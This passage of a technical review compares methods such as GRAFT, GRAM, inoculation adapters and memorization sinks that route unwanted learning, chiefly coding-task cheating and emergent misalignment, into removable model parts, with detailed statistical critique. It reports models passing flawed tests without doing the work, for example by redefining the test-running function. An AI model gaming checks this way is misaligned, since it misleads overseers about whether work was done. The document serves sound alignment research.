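The third experiment used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The data came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of transcripts in which leading language models work through coding tasks over many turns. Half of the chosen transcripts showed cheating. Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of these, or 10% of all the data, and treated everything else as unlabelled. Training on the unlabelled transcripts, about 44% of which therefore showed cheating, updated both adapters. The anchor updates used a random 1% of the unlabelled data, including some cheating.

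The researchers tested each model on 99 new tasks with flaws that made cheating possible. Most models made four attempts at each task with ordinary instructions. In a separate test, each model made one attempt per task with an added instruction to get past the checks without doing the work. A separate language model judged whether each attempt involved cheating.

| Model | Cheating under ordinary instructions | Cheating when asked to |
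|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without further training | Below about 5% | About 30% |
| Trained on perfectly filtered data | Below about 5% | About 30% |
| Unrouted control after deletion | Below about 5% | About 80% |
| GRAFT after deletion | Below about 5% | 0% |

Training taught the control to cheat, and deleting one adapter left much of that learning in place. When asked to cheat, the control did so far more often than the untrained model. Under ordinary instructions, however, it cheated about as rarely as the model that had never seen a cheating transcript, and it solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. A developer who ran only this second test would have good reason to prefer the control and conclude that the labels were unnecessary.

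The ordinary test misses this because the rates are so close to zero. Suppose training adds 2 to a model's log-odds of cheating. If the model would otherwise cheat on 0.5% of tasks, this raises the rate to 3.6%, or about three more tasks out of 99. If a prompt has already brought the rate to 30%, the same addition raises it to 76%, or about 45 more tasks. Random variation can easily hide the first difference but not the second. A low cheating rate can therefore mean either that the tendency is gone or that the starting rate was too low for the test to detect it.

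The model with no intervention gives a rough measurement of the control before deletion. Ward and colleagues describe the control as updating both adapters on all the data, which rules out anchor updates that train only one. So the two models were trained the same way and differed only in the deletion. The model with no intervention cheated on more than about 5% of tasks under ordinary instructions. Deletion alone brought the rate below that level, even though the deleted adapter had no special connection with cheating. The reported figures are averages over deleting either adapter, so they describe the effect of removing an arbitrary one of the two.

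These results resemble the invented example of the spreading account, in which a half-undone model cheated on 88% of tasks when asked to and the base model on 27%. Going from 30% to 80% is a rise of 2.2 in log-odds. If deletion left half of the change, the full model would have cheated on about 97% of tasks when asked, which is plausible. But the same rise should also have appeared under ordinary instructions. For the control to stay below 5% there, the untrained model would have had to cheat on no more than about 0.6% of tasks. If its rate was higher, training must have increased cheating more with the prompt than without it.

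There is good reason to expect this, because the test uses the same prompt that was used to produce Terminal Wrench's cheating transcripts. Ward and colleagues removed the prompt from the training data, but the transcripts still show how a model behaves after reading it. It may therefore be more likely than any other prompt that asks for cheating to bring back what the model learned from the transcripts. A different prompt might produce a smaller gap between the control and the untrained model.

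GRAFT's score of 0% is lower than any of the three accounts would predict. If deletion had only removed the learned cheating, the model should have cheated on about 30% of tasks when asked, as the untrained model did. Ward and colleagues read its attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly, which they note may be undesirable because the model is not following its instructions. One possible explanation is that the removable adapter pushed the model towards cheating on every training transcript, including honest ones, and the kept adapter learned to push the other way. With the removable adapter gone, only that opposite push would remain. The deployed model would then be suppressing its original readiness to cheat, as well as lacking what the deleted adapter had learned.

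The test was large enough for the main result. With one attempt at each of 99 tasks, the 90% confidence interval is about 23% to 38% for a rate of 30%, 73% to 86% for a rate of 80%, and 0% to 2.7% for a rate of zero, so the intervals don't overlap. But Ward and colleagues trained each method only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The labels were also missing at random, which is easier for routing to handle than a monitor that consistently misses the same kinds of cases. The control lacked GRAFT's anchor updates, but these probably don't explain the difference, because they involved only 1% of the unlabelled data and included cheating.

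### Turning off the masks in GRAM

GRAFT's control divides the learning between two new adapters of equal size. GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, gives a better idea of what a small removable part does when a large part can also learn. In their models trained on children's stories, the core had 1,856 neurons in each MLP and the module for each removable topic had 192.

The experiment varied how often the core learned from the removable topics. At a setting of 0, a mask blocked all updates to the core from those topics, so only the module learned from them. At a setting of 1, there was no masking and the core learned from every story. A module was active on half of the general batches throughout. The table gives compute ratios averaged over three runs and includes the filtered model described earlier for comparison.

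| How often the core learned from removable topics | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% of the time | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtered model | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Masking affects how much knowledge of the removed topics remains in the core after deletion. Without masking, the core's score on those topics was 0.89 instead of 0.69, well above the filtered model's 0.78. After a little further training it reached 0.97, equal to the model's score on general stories and close to the 0.98 of the unlearning method MaxEnt. A developer who wanted to keep this knowledge from users would have gained very little from deletion without masking.

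Full masking, which blocked every update, also made the core worse at stories in general, and its score fell to 0.88 even on the topics that the model was supposed to keep. Some of the difference in scores on the removed topics therefore comes from a weaker core. Dividing those scores by the scores on general stories gives 0.77 with full masking and 0.92 without, so most of the difference remains.

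Relearning raised the score by 0.08 without masking, by 0.09 with full masking and by 0.09 in the filtered model. The unmasked core ended higher, at 0.97, because it started higher. It had learned the removable topics in the ordinary way, and most of that knowledge was already visible after deletion. Its final score is therefore not good evidence that further training brought out hidden knowledge in the core.

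Even without masking, deleting a module lowered its topic's score from 1.04 to 0.89. These scores are compute ratios derived from a power law, so their logarithms are a better guide to differences in loss. On a log scale, the gap between kept and removed topics was about 64% as large without masking as with full masking. By this measure, most of the effect of switching a module off did not depend on the masks.

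The filtered model allows another rough estimate of how much the module learned. It scored 0.78 on topics it had never seen, which is what a model of this size can manage from general stories alone. The unmasked model scored 1.04 with the relevant module in place. Deleting the module lowered the score to 0.89, a little over half of the way to 0.78 on the logarithmic scale. The module therefore accounted for around half of what the model had gained from training on the topic, although it was only about a tenth as wide as the core and the core was free to learn all of it.

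This is the best support in these experiments for a version of the capacity account. The module absorbed much more than its size would suggest, even though no mask kept the core from learning. But the labels still decided when each module ran, which allowed it to specialise in its own topic. The sweep therefore isolates the effect of blocking updates, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of spare capacity. To isolate spare capacity, Roland and colleagues would have had to run every module on all of the text, update everything, and then delete one module.

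## Giving the removable part a head start

In GRAM and GRAFT, the removable part starts with no more knowledge of the unwanted subject than the kept part has, and labelled examples specialise it during training. Other methods give the removable part a head start by training the unwanted behaviour, or at least a tendency towards it, into that part before the main training begins. If a head start is enough to keep the behaviour out of the kept part, the main training needs no labels. If removable parts work equally well with and without a head start, that favours the capacity account.

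### Frozen adapters that already have the trait

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, called their version security vectors. They wanted to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on data containing harmful answers without making the model harmful. They first froze the model and trained a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful questions and answers. Then they froze the adapter, left it attached while they trained the model's own weights on the fine-tuning data, and detached it afterwards.

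The method relies on a model learning from its errors. With the adapter attached, the model already gives harmful answers, so harmful examples produce little error and barely change its weights.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, the model gave answers with the worst possible harmfulness score to 55% of test questions. With the frozen adapter attached during training, the rate afterwards was 0%, the same as before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed in facts about 100 invented people, the model still learned to recite them all, and its rate of harmful answers stayed at 0%. In another test, they trained the model on ten examples in which the assistant calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent". The model picked up the name but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

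In these experiments, the removable adapter was frozen while all of the old weights could change, so the adapter took up nothing during the main training. It kept harmful behaviour out of the old weights only by making the examples unsurprising. This protection weakened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used for the adapter, and returned when they trained a new adapter at the higher rate. They suspect the original adapter was not robust to such large changes in the rest of the model. Their ablations varied the learning rate and the length of training but not the adapter's content, so they do not show that its harmful content mattered.

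Riché and colleagues did vary the content. In their method, the kept part is a second LoRA adapter, and the original model stays frozen throughout:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach a new adapter, and train the new one on data that shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the other.

They tested this in nine setups, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The inoculation adapter was trained without any of the sports advice, on 5,000 ordinary conversations whose answers another model had rewritten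 to be malicious. Adapters trained on data closer to the main task worked no better.

On average across the nine setups, inoculation adapters strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but the models learned less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting. The confidence intervals are wide, and results varied a lot between setups.

In one setup, Riché and colleagues tested a new skill by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 50,000 answers written in French and then encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The model could not use this cipher on request before training. With an inoculation adapter that could already use the cipher, the kept adapter learned to answer in French, even though its training data contained no plain-text French, but it did not reliably learn to encode. A head start can therefore keep out a new capability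 as well as a readiness to misbehave. However, the model gained little of this capability even from ordinary fine-tuning on all 50,000 examples, after which its decoded French scored only a little above 0.20 out of 1 for quality.

### How much the kept part still has to learn

An invented example shows why the strength of the head start matters. Suppose a base model shows a trait on 2% of prompts, or log-odds of about −4, and the training data shows it on 88%, or about +2. Ordinary training then has to raise the log-odds by about 6. The table assumes that the contributions of the two parts add up.

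| What the frozen adapter supplies | What the kept part learns | Log-odds after deletion | Rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | +2 | 88% |
| +5 | +1 | −3 | 5% |
| +8 | −2 | −6 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the frozen adapter shows the trait more strongly than the data does, so the kept part learns to counteract it. After the adapter is deleted, the model shows the trait less often than the base model did.

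If this explanation is right, the main training should start with a lower loss when the inoculation adapter is attached. Riché and colleagues found this in most of their setups. They also propose that anything the kept adapter still learns about the trait builds on the frozen adapter and stops working without it. In that case, the kept adapter could have learned something about the trait even if the rate is low after deletion.

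Prompts that directly asked for the unwanted trait could still elicit it after training with an inoculation adapter. They also elicited it, but less strongly, in models fine-tuned on data that never showed the trait. Riché and colleagues suspect that any fine-tuning of this kind weakens a model's tendency to refuse. That would explain the effect in the models trained on clean data, but the stronger effect with inoculation adapters could mean that the kept adapter had learned some of the trait.

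### What a frozen control can test

Riché and colleagues repeated the nine setups with two other kinds of frozen adapter. One had random weights, scaled to the same overall size as the inoculation adapter's. The other had learned an irrelevant trait, such as writing in capital letters when the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment. The random adapter did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning in every setup. The irrelevant adapter did better than ordinary fine-tuning in several, but was significantly worse than the inoculation adapter at suppressing the unwanted trait.

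The capacity account is about parameters that can learn, and the random adapter's parameters were frozen, so its failure is not evidence against that account. The random adapter also did not supply the trait, which puts it in the first row of the table above. In that case, every account predicts that the kept adapter will learn the whole trait.

The random-adapter control does count against the idea that any frozen attachment disrupts training enough to prevent the trait from forming. But the random adapter may have changed the model's behaviour too little to test this well. A trained adapter responds to patterns that occur often in the model's activations, while random weights of the same size mostly respond to patterns that rarely occur. The irrelevant adapter is a better control because it had learned a real trait.

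The irrelevant adapter reduced the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Riché and colleagues suggest that the kept adapter had learned both traits in a form that partly depended on the irrelevant adapter being attached. If so, deleting a part can weaken a behaviour that the part never learned. This could also explain some of the fall after deletion in other experiments, especially those without anchor updates, which train the kept part alone.

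The substitute adapter would have to be trainable to test spare capacity. It was trainable in GRAFT's unrouted control, which still cheated on about 22% of attempts in the arithmetic game.

Riché and colleagues also built a variant that comes closer to routing. For each token, a small trainable gate produces a list *g* of numbers between 0 and 1. The two adapters then change the output for an input *x* by

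*A*<sub>1</sub>(*g* ⊙ *B*<sub>1</sub>*x*) + *A*<sub>2</sub>((1 − *g*) ⊙ *B*<sub>2</sub>*x*)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>1</sub> belong to the frozen inoculation adapter, and *A*<sub>2</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> belong to the kept one. As the gate opens, the inoculation adapter contributes more and the kept adapter contributes less. The kept adapter's gradients shrink too, so the gate reduces what it learns from that token without needing a label.

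With this variant, models learned about as much of the wanted trait as with ordinary fine-tuning, but suppression of the unwanted trait was weaker than with the plain inoculation adapter. Removing the gates for deployment may partly explain this. The gates start half open, so the kept adapter initially trains at half strength. Removing them restores it to full strength, which would amplify everything it had learned, including any of the unwanted trait.

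### Routing by a nonsense direction

A fully trained adapter is a large head start. In the post on steering vectors, the pseudonymous author wassname tested whether a much smaller one would be enough. The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode problems with a loophole. A solution could pass without solving the problem if it defined its own version of the function that runs the tests. The model had two LoRA adapters, one to keep and one to delete.

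The first experiments still used a router, but a steering vector replaced the labels. To make the vector, wassname took about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions and averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two. The router used this vector to select the attempts that looked like cheating, and those attempts updated the removable adapter. For comparison, wassname made a second vector from text about vampires and werewolves, and a third by choosing a direction at random.

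| Direction used for routing | Cheating after deletion |
|---|---|
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

The vampire direction has nothing to do with cheating, but it unexpectedly worked as well as the real one because of how the training batches were built. To save time, wassname had added four ready-made cheating solutions to each batch of about 32 attempts for the first 30 steps, but no ready-made honest ones. The model wrote the rest of each batch itself. The router could therefore succeed by separating the model's own writing from someone else's, which the vampire direction happened to do.

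These results also cannot show that a meaningful direction beats a random one. Each test used 32 prompts, so 9.4% means three cheats, and a difference between zero and three could easily arise by chance. The larger difference, between the random direction and no routing, is of borderline statistical significance.

The random direction is the closest these experiments come to a run with uninformative flags. If the model had started with a cheating rate of 2% and training had raised it to 32%, undoing half of the change would leave 9%. Deletion alone could therefore explain the random direction's result. But a random direction could partly separate the ready-made cheats from the model's own attempts, so the router may also have contributed.

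Next, wassname removed the shortcut and tested how well the directions could identify cheating in the model's own attempts. Accuracy was scored from 0 to 1, with false alarms penalised more than misses. No direction made without labels scored above 0.5, while one fitted to the true labels reached 0.69. Among directions in the model's gradients, the vampire direction scored 0.37 and the one from handwritten examples of cheating only 0.19. The earlier success is therefore little evidence of whether routing works on cheats that a model discovers for itself.

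### Biased starting weights without a router

Although the directions sorted attempts poorly, they could still influence which adapter absorbed what the model learned. In the next experiment, wassname dropped the router and used the direction to set the adapters' starting weights. The removable adapter started out leaning towards cheating, and the kept adapter leaned the opposite way. Every attempt could update both adapters.

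After 30 steps, the model cheated on 52.9% of attempts with both adapters active. Deleting the removable adapter, which here meant resetting it to its starting weights, reduced this to 19.5%. The model then solved 17.2% of problems honestly. The drop in cheating is too large to be chance, but this result does not show that the starting weights caused the drop.

A control reversed the signs, so the kept adapter started out biased towards cheating. If the starting weights determine which adapter learns to cheat, most of the cheating should remain after the removable adapter is deleted. After the deletion, this model cheated on 22% of attempts and solved 15% of problems.

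wassname sees some effect of the sign in this comparison, but the evidence for one is very weak. With 32 prompts, the two cheating rates correspond to about six and seven cheats. The standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, four times the difference itself. Reliably detecting a true gap of 2.5 points would take around 4,000 prompts per model. Some of the reported rates are not whole multiples of 1/32, so they may average several attempts per prompt. Even with 128 independent attempts per model, the standard error would be 5 points, before counting variation between training runs.

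What the 22% means also depends on how often the reversed model cheated before deletion. If it cheated on about half of attempts, like the first model, deleting either adapter removed a similar amount of cheating, and the starting weights made little difference. If it cheated on only slightly more than 22%, deletion removed almost none of the cheating, which would suggest that the kept adapter had learned it. Comparing the two models only after deletion cannot distinguish these cases.

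*vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)* describes the checkpoint that wassname used as the default starting point for the project's routed training. It cheated on about 6.6% of attempts during training, or −2.7 in log-odds. If the biased run started there, training raised the log-odds to +0.1. With an even split, undoing half of that change would leave −1.3, a cheating rate of 22%. The first model's measured rate of 19.5% matches that estimate well within the noise.

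That estimate depends heavily on the starting rate. With its adapter removed, the same checkpoint cheated on about 0% of the test prompts. If the true starting rate was 1%, undoing half of the change would leave about 10%, and the actual deletion undid only a third. Under either assumption about the starting rate, the removable adapter does not seem to have absorbed much more than half of the cheating. With two new adapters, this result fits both the spreading account and the capacity account.

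Training two adapters without bias and then deleting one would show whether the starting weights mattered. wassname tested several other ways of setting the starting weights, but deployed those models with the whole adapter in place. Those tests showed that these starting weights alone did not prevent cheating, but did not measure how much deletion would remove without the bias.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a weak effect from the sign alone. If *G* is the gradient that a free matrix would receive, a small step of plain gradient descent changes a LoRA product *AB* by approximately

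−η(*GB*<sup>T</sup>*B* + *AA*<sup>T</sup>*G*)

*A* and *B* each appear twice in their own terms, so reversing the sign of either doesn't change the result. Two adapters that differ only in sign therefore contribute equally to the first step, regardless of which one pushes the model towards cheating.

A difference can develop later. Suppose each adapter's output is the product of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One adapter starts with *a* = *b* = 1 and the other with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, and training pushes both outputs up in very small steps. The numbers in the first adapter grow, while those in the second shrink towards zero. When the first adapter's output has doubled, it has risen twice as much as the second's, and when it has grown tenfold, ten times as much. The bias therefore matters only if training changes the adapters a lot relative to their starting weights, and 30 steps may not have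 been enough. This initial symmetry is specific to linear adapters. The neurons in an MLP adapter respond differently to positive and negative inputs, so a sign could matter from the first step.

### Three ways to keep unflagged cheating out

The methods in this comparison differ in how they could limit what the kept part learns from unflagged cheating. The three mechanisms that Ward and colleagues propose for GRAFT each reduce a different factor in a simple product:

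learning in the kept part ≈ number of unflagged cheats × size of each update × kept part's share

Preempting exploration reduces the number of unflagged cheats, and inoculation reduces the size of each update. Absorption, in Ward and colleagues' narrow sense, reduces the share of each update that goes to the kept part.

| Method | Number of unflagged cheats | Size of each update | Kept part's share |
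|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen random adapter, fine-tuning | Fixed by the data | Unchanged | All of it |
| Inoculation adapter, fine-tuning | Fixed by the data | Falls | All of it |
| Biased starting weights, reinforcement learning | Little change expected | Little change at first | Starts near half and may fall |
| GRAFT, fine-tuning | Fixed by the data | Can fall | Starts near half and may fall |
| GRAFT, reinforcement learning | Can fall | Can fall | Starts near half and may fall |

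Inoculation adapters help separate the mechanisms because, during fine-tuning, they can reduce only the size of the updates. If GRAFT keeps out more cheating than an inoculation adapter does under the same conditions, a frozen head start cannot fully explain GRAFT's effect.

Ward and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-32B and transcripts of coding tasks. For the inoculation adapter, they trained the removable adapter only on the labelled cheating transcripts, froze it, and then trained the kept adapter on the unlabelled data. GRAFT did better, which they take as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter "is not the whole story". Models trained with either method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks under ordinary instructions, so GRAFT's advantage must come mainly from the test that asked for cheating, the number of tasks solved correctly, or both.

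The result does not establish absorption, because GRAFT's adapter also had more chances to learn to cheat. It trained on the unlabelled data, which contained four times as many cheating transcripts as the labelled data. The frozen adapter did not, so GRAFT's may simply have become better at making cheating unsurprising. Ward and colleagues describe GRAFT as a kind of inoculation adapter that keeps learning during the main training.

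The choice of examples may also have put the inoculation adapter at a disadvantage. Riché and colleagues train theirs on data that shows the unwanted trait without the wanted one, but the labelled transcripts also show how a coding agent reads files, runs commands and works through a task. A frozen adapter trained on them would supply some of those skills, so training would put less pressure on the kept adapter to learn them. Deleting the frozen adapter could then remove useful skills along with the cheating.

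A further run could distinguish the effect of a better head start from that of absorption. Researchers could take the removable adapter from a finished GRAFT run, freeze it, and train a new kept adapter beside it on the same unlabelled data. If the new model cheated as little as GRAFT's, a frozen adapter with a strong enough head start would be enough. If it cheated more, the removable adapter's ability to keep learning would probably matter. Researchers would also need to repeat the existing comparison, which used only one training run per method.

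In reinforcement learning, a kind of head start can arise without anyone designing it, because some forms of cheating are more common than others when training begins. If the monitor catches the common form, the removable adapter specialises early. If the monitor misses it, both adapters learn to cheat together before many flagged examples arrive. The second case might explain GRAFT's failure in the addition task with the swapped monitor. Before training, about 12% of the model's attempts used the form of cheating that the swapped monitor misses, and only about 3% used the form it catches.

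But the task about household objects started with almost the same imbalance. The model used the missed form on 6.4% of attempts and the caught form on 1.6%. GRAFT still worked well on that task, so the initial ratio alone cannot explain the difference. Counts of flagged and unflagged cheats throughout both runs would be more informative, because a form that is rare at first can become common before the removable adapter has specialised.

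## Deleting experts and neurons added for unlearning

Developers can remove adapters and reserved neurons cleanly because they set those parts aside before training. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into separate parts, so a developer might instead train it as usual, find the experts that hold an unwanted behaviour and delete them. This works only if training concentrates the behaviour in a few experts on its own.

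### What a router does with a behaviour

In each block of a mixture-of-experts model, the router scores every expert for the current token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The block's output for an input *x* is

Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

where the sum covers the selected experts, *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is a weight based on its score.

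An expert that does not run gets no gradient, so the router also determines which experts learn from a token. But nobody specifies what the router should separate, and the parameters shared by all tokens, such as those in attention, learn from every token. Gradient routing, by contrast, lets the removable part run on unlabelled examples.

Developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly over the experts, so each of 64 experts would handle about one sixty-fourth of the work. If a behaviour shows up in only a few tokens, an expert that handles it would have to do other work too, and deleting the expert would also remove that work.

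The evidence on what experts specialise in is mixed. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) cites earlier findings that experts mostly divide tokens by low-level syntactic features and that different experts often learn the same things, although some work found a degree of specialisation by language or broad topic. Roland and colleagues cite a finding that a task's tokens tend to go to a small group of experts, but also evidence that experts do not reliably separate by subject.

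Even if most tokens of a cheating attempt go to the same few experts, those experts may not have learned to cheat. They might run because the attempt consists of code, in which case deleting them would make the model worse at honest coding. Cheating could also survive the deletion of experts that did learn it, because the router sends the affected tokens to the experts with the next-highest scores, and the model could still cheat if these learned similar things.

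A test of expert pruning needs a control in which researchers delete the same number of experts at random. Ideally, the random experts would run about as often as the targeted ones, because deleting experts that run often does more damage. If both deletions reduced the log-odds of cheating by the same fraction, targeting specific experts would have contributed nothing.

### One expert per subject

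DEMix replaces the learned router with subject labels. According to Cloud and colleagues, disabling a subject's expert in the original work could approximate a model that had never trained on that subject. In their own test on forest stories, this worked only when every forest story had a label.

Missing labels quickly undermine the design. Forest stories were a fifth of the data. If half of them had no label, the forest expert would train on 10% of all stories. The other expert would train on just as many forest stories, plus the ordinary stories that make up the other 80% of the data and also teach it English.

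Complete labels are not always enough either. Roland and colleagues tried DEMix on their children's stories with every label present. Averaged over three runs, the compute ratio was 0.25 on general stories, 0.18 on topics whose expert was active and 0.26 on topics whose expert they had removed. The model was no worse at a topic without its expert than with it. They blame the lack of a large shared core, which meant each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the data. For one topic, that share was only about a forty-eighth of the stories. This explains the poor topic experts better than it explains the low score on general stories, which made up most of the data.

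### Looking for the location afterwards

Ghosal and colleagues tested how well one can find and delete memorised text after ordinary training. They trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories and another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. The model memorised the repeated stories almost word for word. In a second version, they added strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two standard methods to identify the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off.

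Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively and did little damage to the rest of the model, but it was much less successful with ordinary stories. Pruning generally did more damage, and both methods did more damage when the target was an ordinary story than when it was a random string.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, in which the model memorises a natural story partly with the features it uses to understand stories in general. They also studied a simplified linear network that could store a memorised example either in features it already used or in unused ones. They proved that gradient descent does not converge to the solution that keeps the example separate, because reusing existing features requires smaller weights.

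This counts against the simplest capacity account, because the network had room to store the example separately and training did not use that room. The unused features in the proof differ from a newly attached adapter, but training should show the same tendency to use existing features whenever the old weights can still learn.

Other work has had more success finding specialised neurons. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues identified separate sets of neurons for memorising and for generalising in a GPT-2 model trained from scratch and a Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned with LoRA. They could push a model towards either behaviour by changing the activity of these neurons. But the neurons that can steer a behaviour are not necessarily where the model stores it.

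Researchers can test a method for locating knowledge in a trained model only if they already know where that knowledge is stored. They cannot rely on a second such method to find out, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the location themselves. They continued training two language models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on general text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and birthplaces. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while general text could update all of them.

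The unlearning methods then had to make the models forget three of the groups and remember the other three. Changing eligible weights at random would put about 15% of the changes in the right place. Boglioni and colleagues report that leading methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and that attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method that was given the correct locations erased the details thoroughly and resisted the same attacks.

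These models had no spare parameters. The chosen weights were a random sample of the models' existing weights, so only the masks determined where the details were stored. Steering can therefore confine learning without extra capacity, at least when every example has a label. But the chosen weights also serve other functions, so setting them to zero would damage the model in a way that deleting an added adapter need not.

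### Neurons set aside for memorised text

Ghosal and colleagues proposed choosing which neurons to remove before training, without specifying what those neurons should learn. Their method, called memorization sinks, runs some neurons in each MLP on every text and sets the rest aside as a pool of sinks. Each text's identifier determines which sinks run with it, so a repeated text always uses the same ones. The method doesn't mask gradients or label any text as unwanted. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

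The method relies on interference. When a repeated story appears, both the shared neurons and the story's sinks learn it. Until it appears again, every other text partly overwrites what the shared neurons learned. The story's sinks run less often, so they retain more. Over time, the sinks predict the story well enough that little error remains for the shared neurons to correct. Ward and colleagues call this last step inoculation.

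In the main small-scale test, 30% of the neurons were sinks, and each story used 30% of those. With the sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories was roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, whereas the ordinary model's loss on them was close to zero. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deletion closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

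In the small-scale experiment, the loss on the repeated stories with the sinks switched off began to rise in the later part of training, although the model was still training on those stories. The shared neurons seem to have memorised some of the text early on and then lost it. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since the model with its sinks off remained good at new stories. This is some of the most direct evidence that a removable part can take over more of the learning late in a run. However, it concerns exact memorisation, which other training easily overwrites. A habit such as cheating, which many different examples reinforce, may not fade from the shared neurons in the same way.

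An experiment by Ghosal and colleagues comes close to testing whether spare capacity is enough. They gave some repetitions of a story the wrong identifier, which activated a different set of sinks. The number of sinks, the fraction active at any time and the final deletion stayed the same. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of repetitions, but at 50% it isolated the memorised text noticeably less well. Having removable neurons was therefore not enough, because each story also had to activate the same ones consistently. Since the wrong identifiers only weakened the steering, the experiment does not show how much the sinks would absorb with no consistent identifiers at all.

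The harm done by wrong identifiers also seems to conflict with a claim by Shilov and colleagues that memorization sinks are among the methods that benefit from absorption. If a story's own sinks readily absorbed its repetitions with wrong identifiers, the harm should have been smaller. But such a repetition would have activated only about 30% of those sinks, which may be too few for absorption to work.

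Ghosal and colleagues also tried masking gradients, so that repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons and other stories updated only the general ones. This model was worse at new stories even before deletion, because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made it worse still, and did more damage the longer the model had trained. The general neurons had adapted to the memorization neurons, even though the two groups never learned from the same story. Anchor updates address this problem, and sinks reduce it in a similar way, since any particular sink is usually off.

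### Six million removable sources

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the idea from repeated texts to sources of knowledge. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a source that someone might later want to remove. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. Each article's title determined which 100 sinks were active for that article.

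They measured recall by dividing the probability the model gave to a correct answer by the average for plausible wrong ones, and counted a ratio above 1 as recall. They then switched from an article's own sinks to those of the most similar other article. The ratio mostly collapsed towards zero for facts that appeared only in the first article, but hardly changed for facts that also appeared elsewhere. A model retrained without the article gave closely matching results, and it too could still work out some of the facts that only that article had stated. Two gradient-based unlearning methods damaged recall of the shared facts about as fast as recall of the article-specific ones.

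An article's sinks made up a sixth of the neurons active in each MLP while the model read it. If learning had been spread evenly across the active neurons, most of the article's unique facts would have stayed in the shared neurons. The sinks evidently held more than their proportional share, which Ghosal and colleagues again attribute to the sinks' protection from interference. Unlike the modules of Roland and colleagues, this design never blocks updates to the shared neurons.

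This removal differs from the deletions described so far because no set of neurons belongs to one article. With six million articles and 100 sinks per article, each sink is shared by about 75,000 articles. An article's facts depend on a particular combination of sinks, and the main test stopped using that combination without changing any weights. Anyone able to switch it back on could recover the facts. Setting the 100 sinks to zero would make the removal permanent, but other articles would each lose 1.25 of their 100 sinks on average. The damage would be small at first but would grow with more removals.

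### Moving unwanted learning into new neurons

Sinks must be present from the start of training, and Cloud and colleagues' procedure failed on already trained models. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) overcame this limitation in image classifiers by first making the old weights forget.

Their method is for a developer who discovers, after training, that some images had the wrong labels, but who has found only some of them. It has four steps:

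1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the network.
2. Train the original part away from the wrong labels of the known corrupted images, until it gives those labels less than 20% of the time.
3. Train the whole network on all the data, including the corrupted images. The known corrupted images all use the same random fifth of the new neurons, and every other image uses a random fifth of its own. Keep pushing the original part away from the known wrong labels.
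4. Delete the new neurons.

The second and third steps alternate for up to ten passes through the data. After the second step, the original part makes errors on the corrupted images again, so the new neurons have something to learn. Because the known corrupted images share one set of neurons, that set comes to carry the corruption. An undiscovered corrupted image uses only about a fifth of those neurons, but that may be enough to supply the wrong label, leaving the original part with less to learn.

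Schoepf and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 corrupted images, varying the share known to be corrupted (the discovery rate) from 10% to 100%. They used three kinds of corruption, from least to most regular: random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a small visual trigger that always came with the same wrong label. The network could learn a general rule from the trigger. The table gives averages over all three kinds and all ten discovery rates for one type of network.

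| Method | Corrupted images given their true label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Step 2 alone | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM with ordinary fine-tuning in place of redirection | 77.3% | 90.4% |
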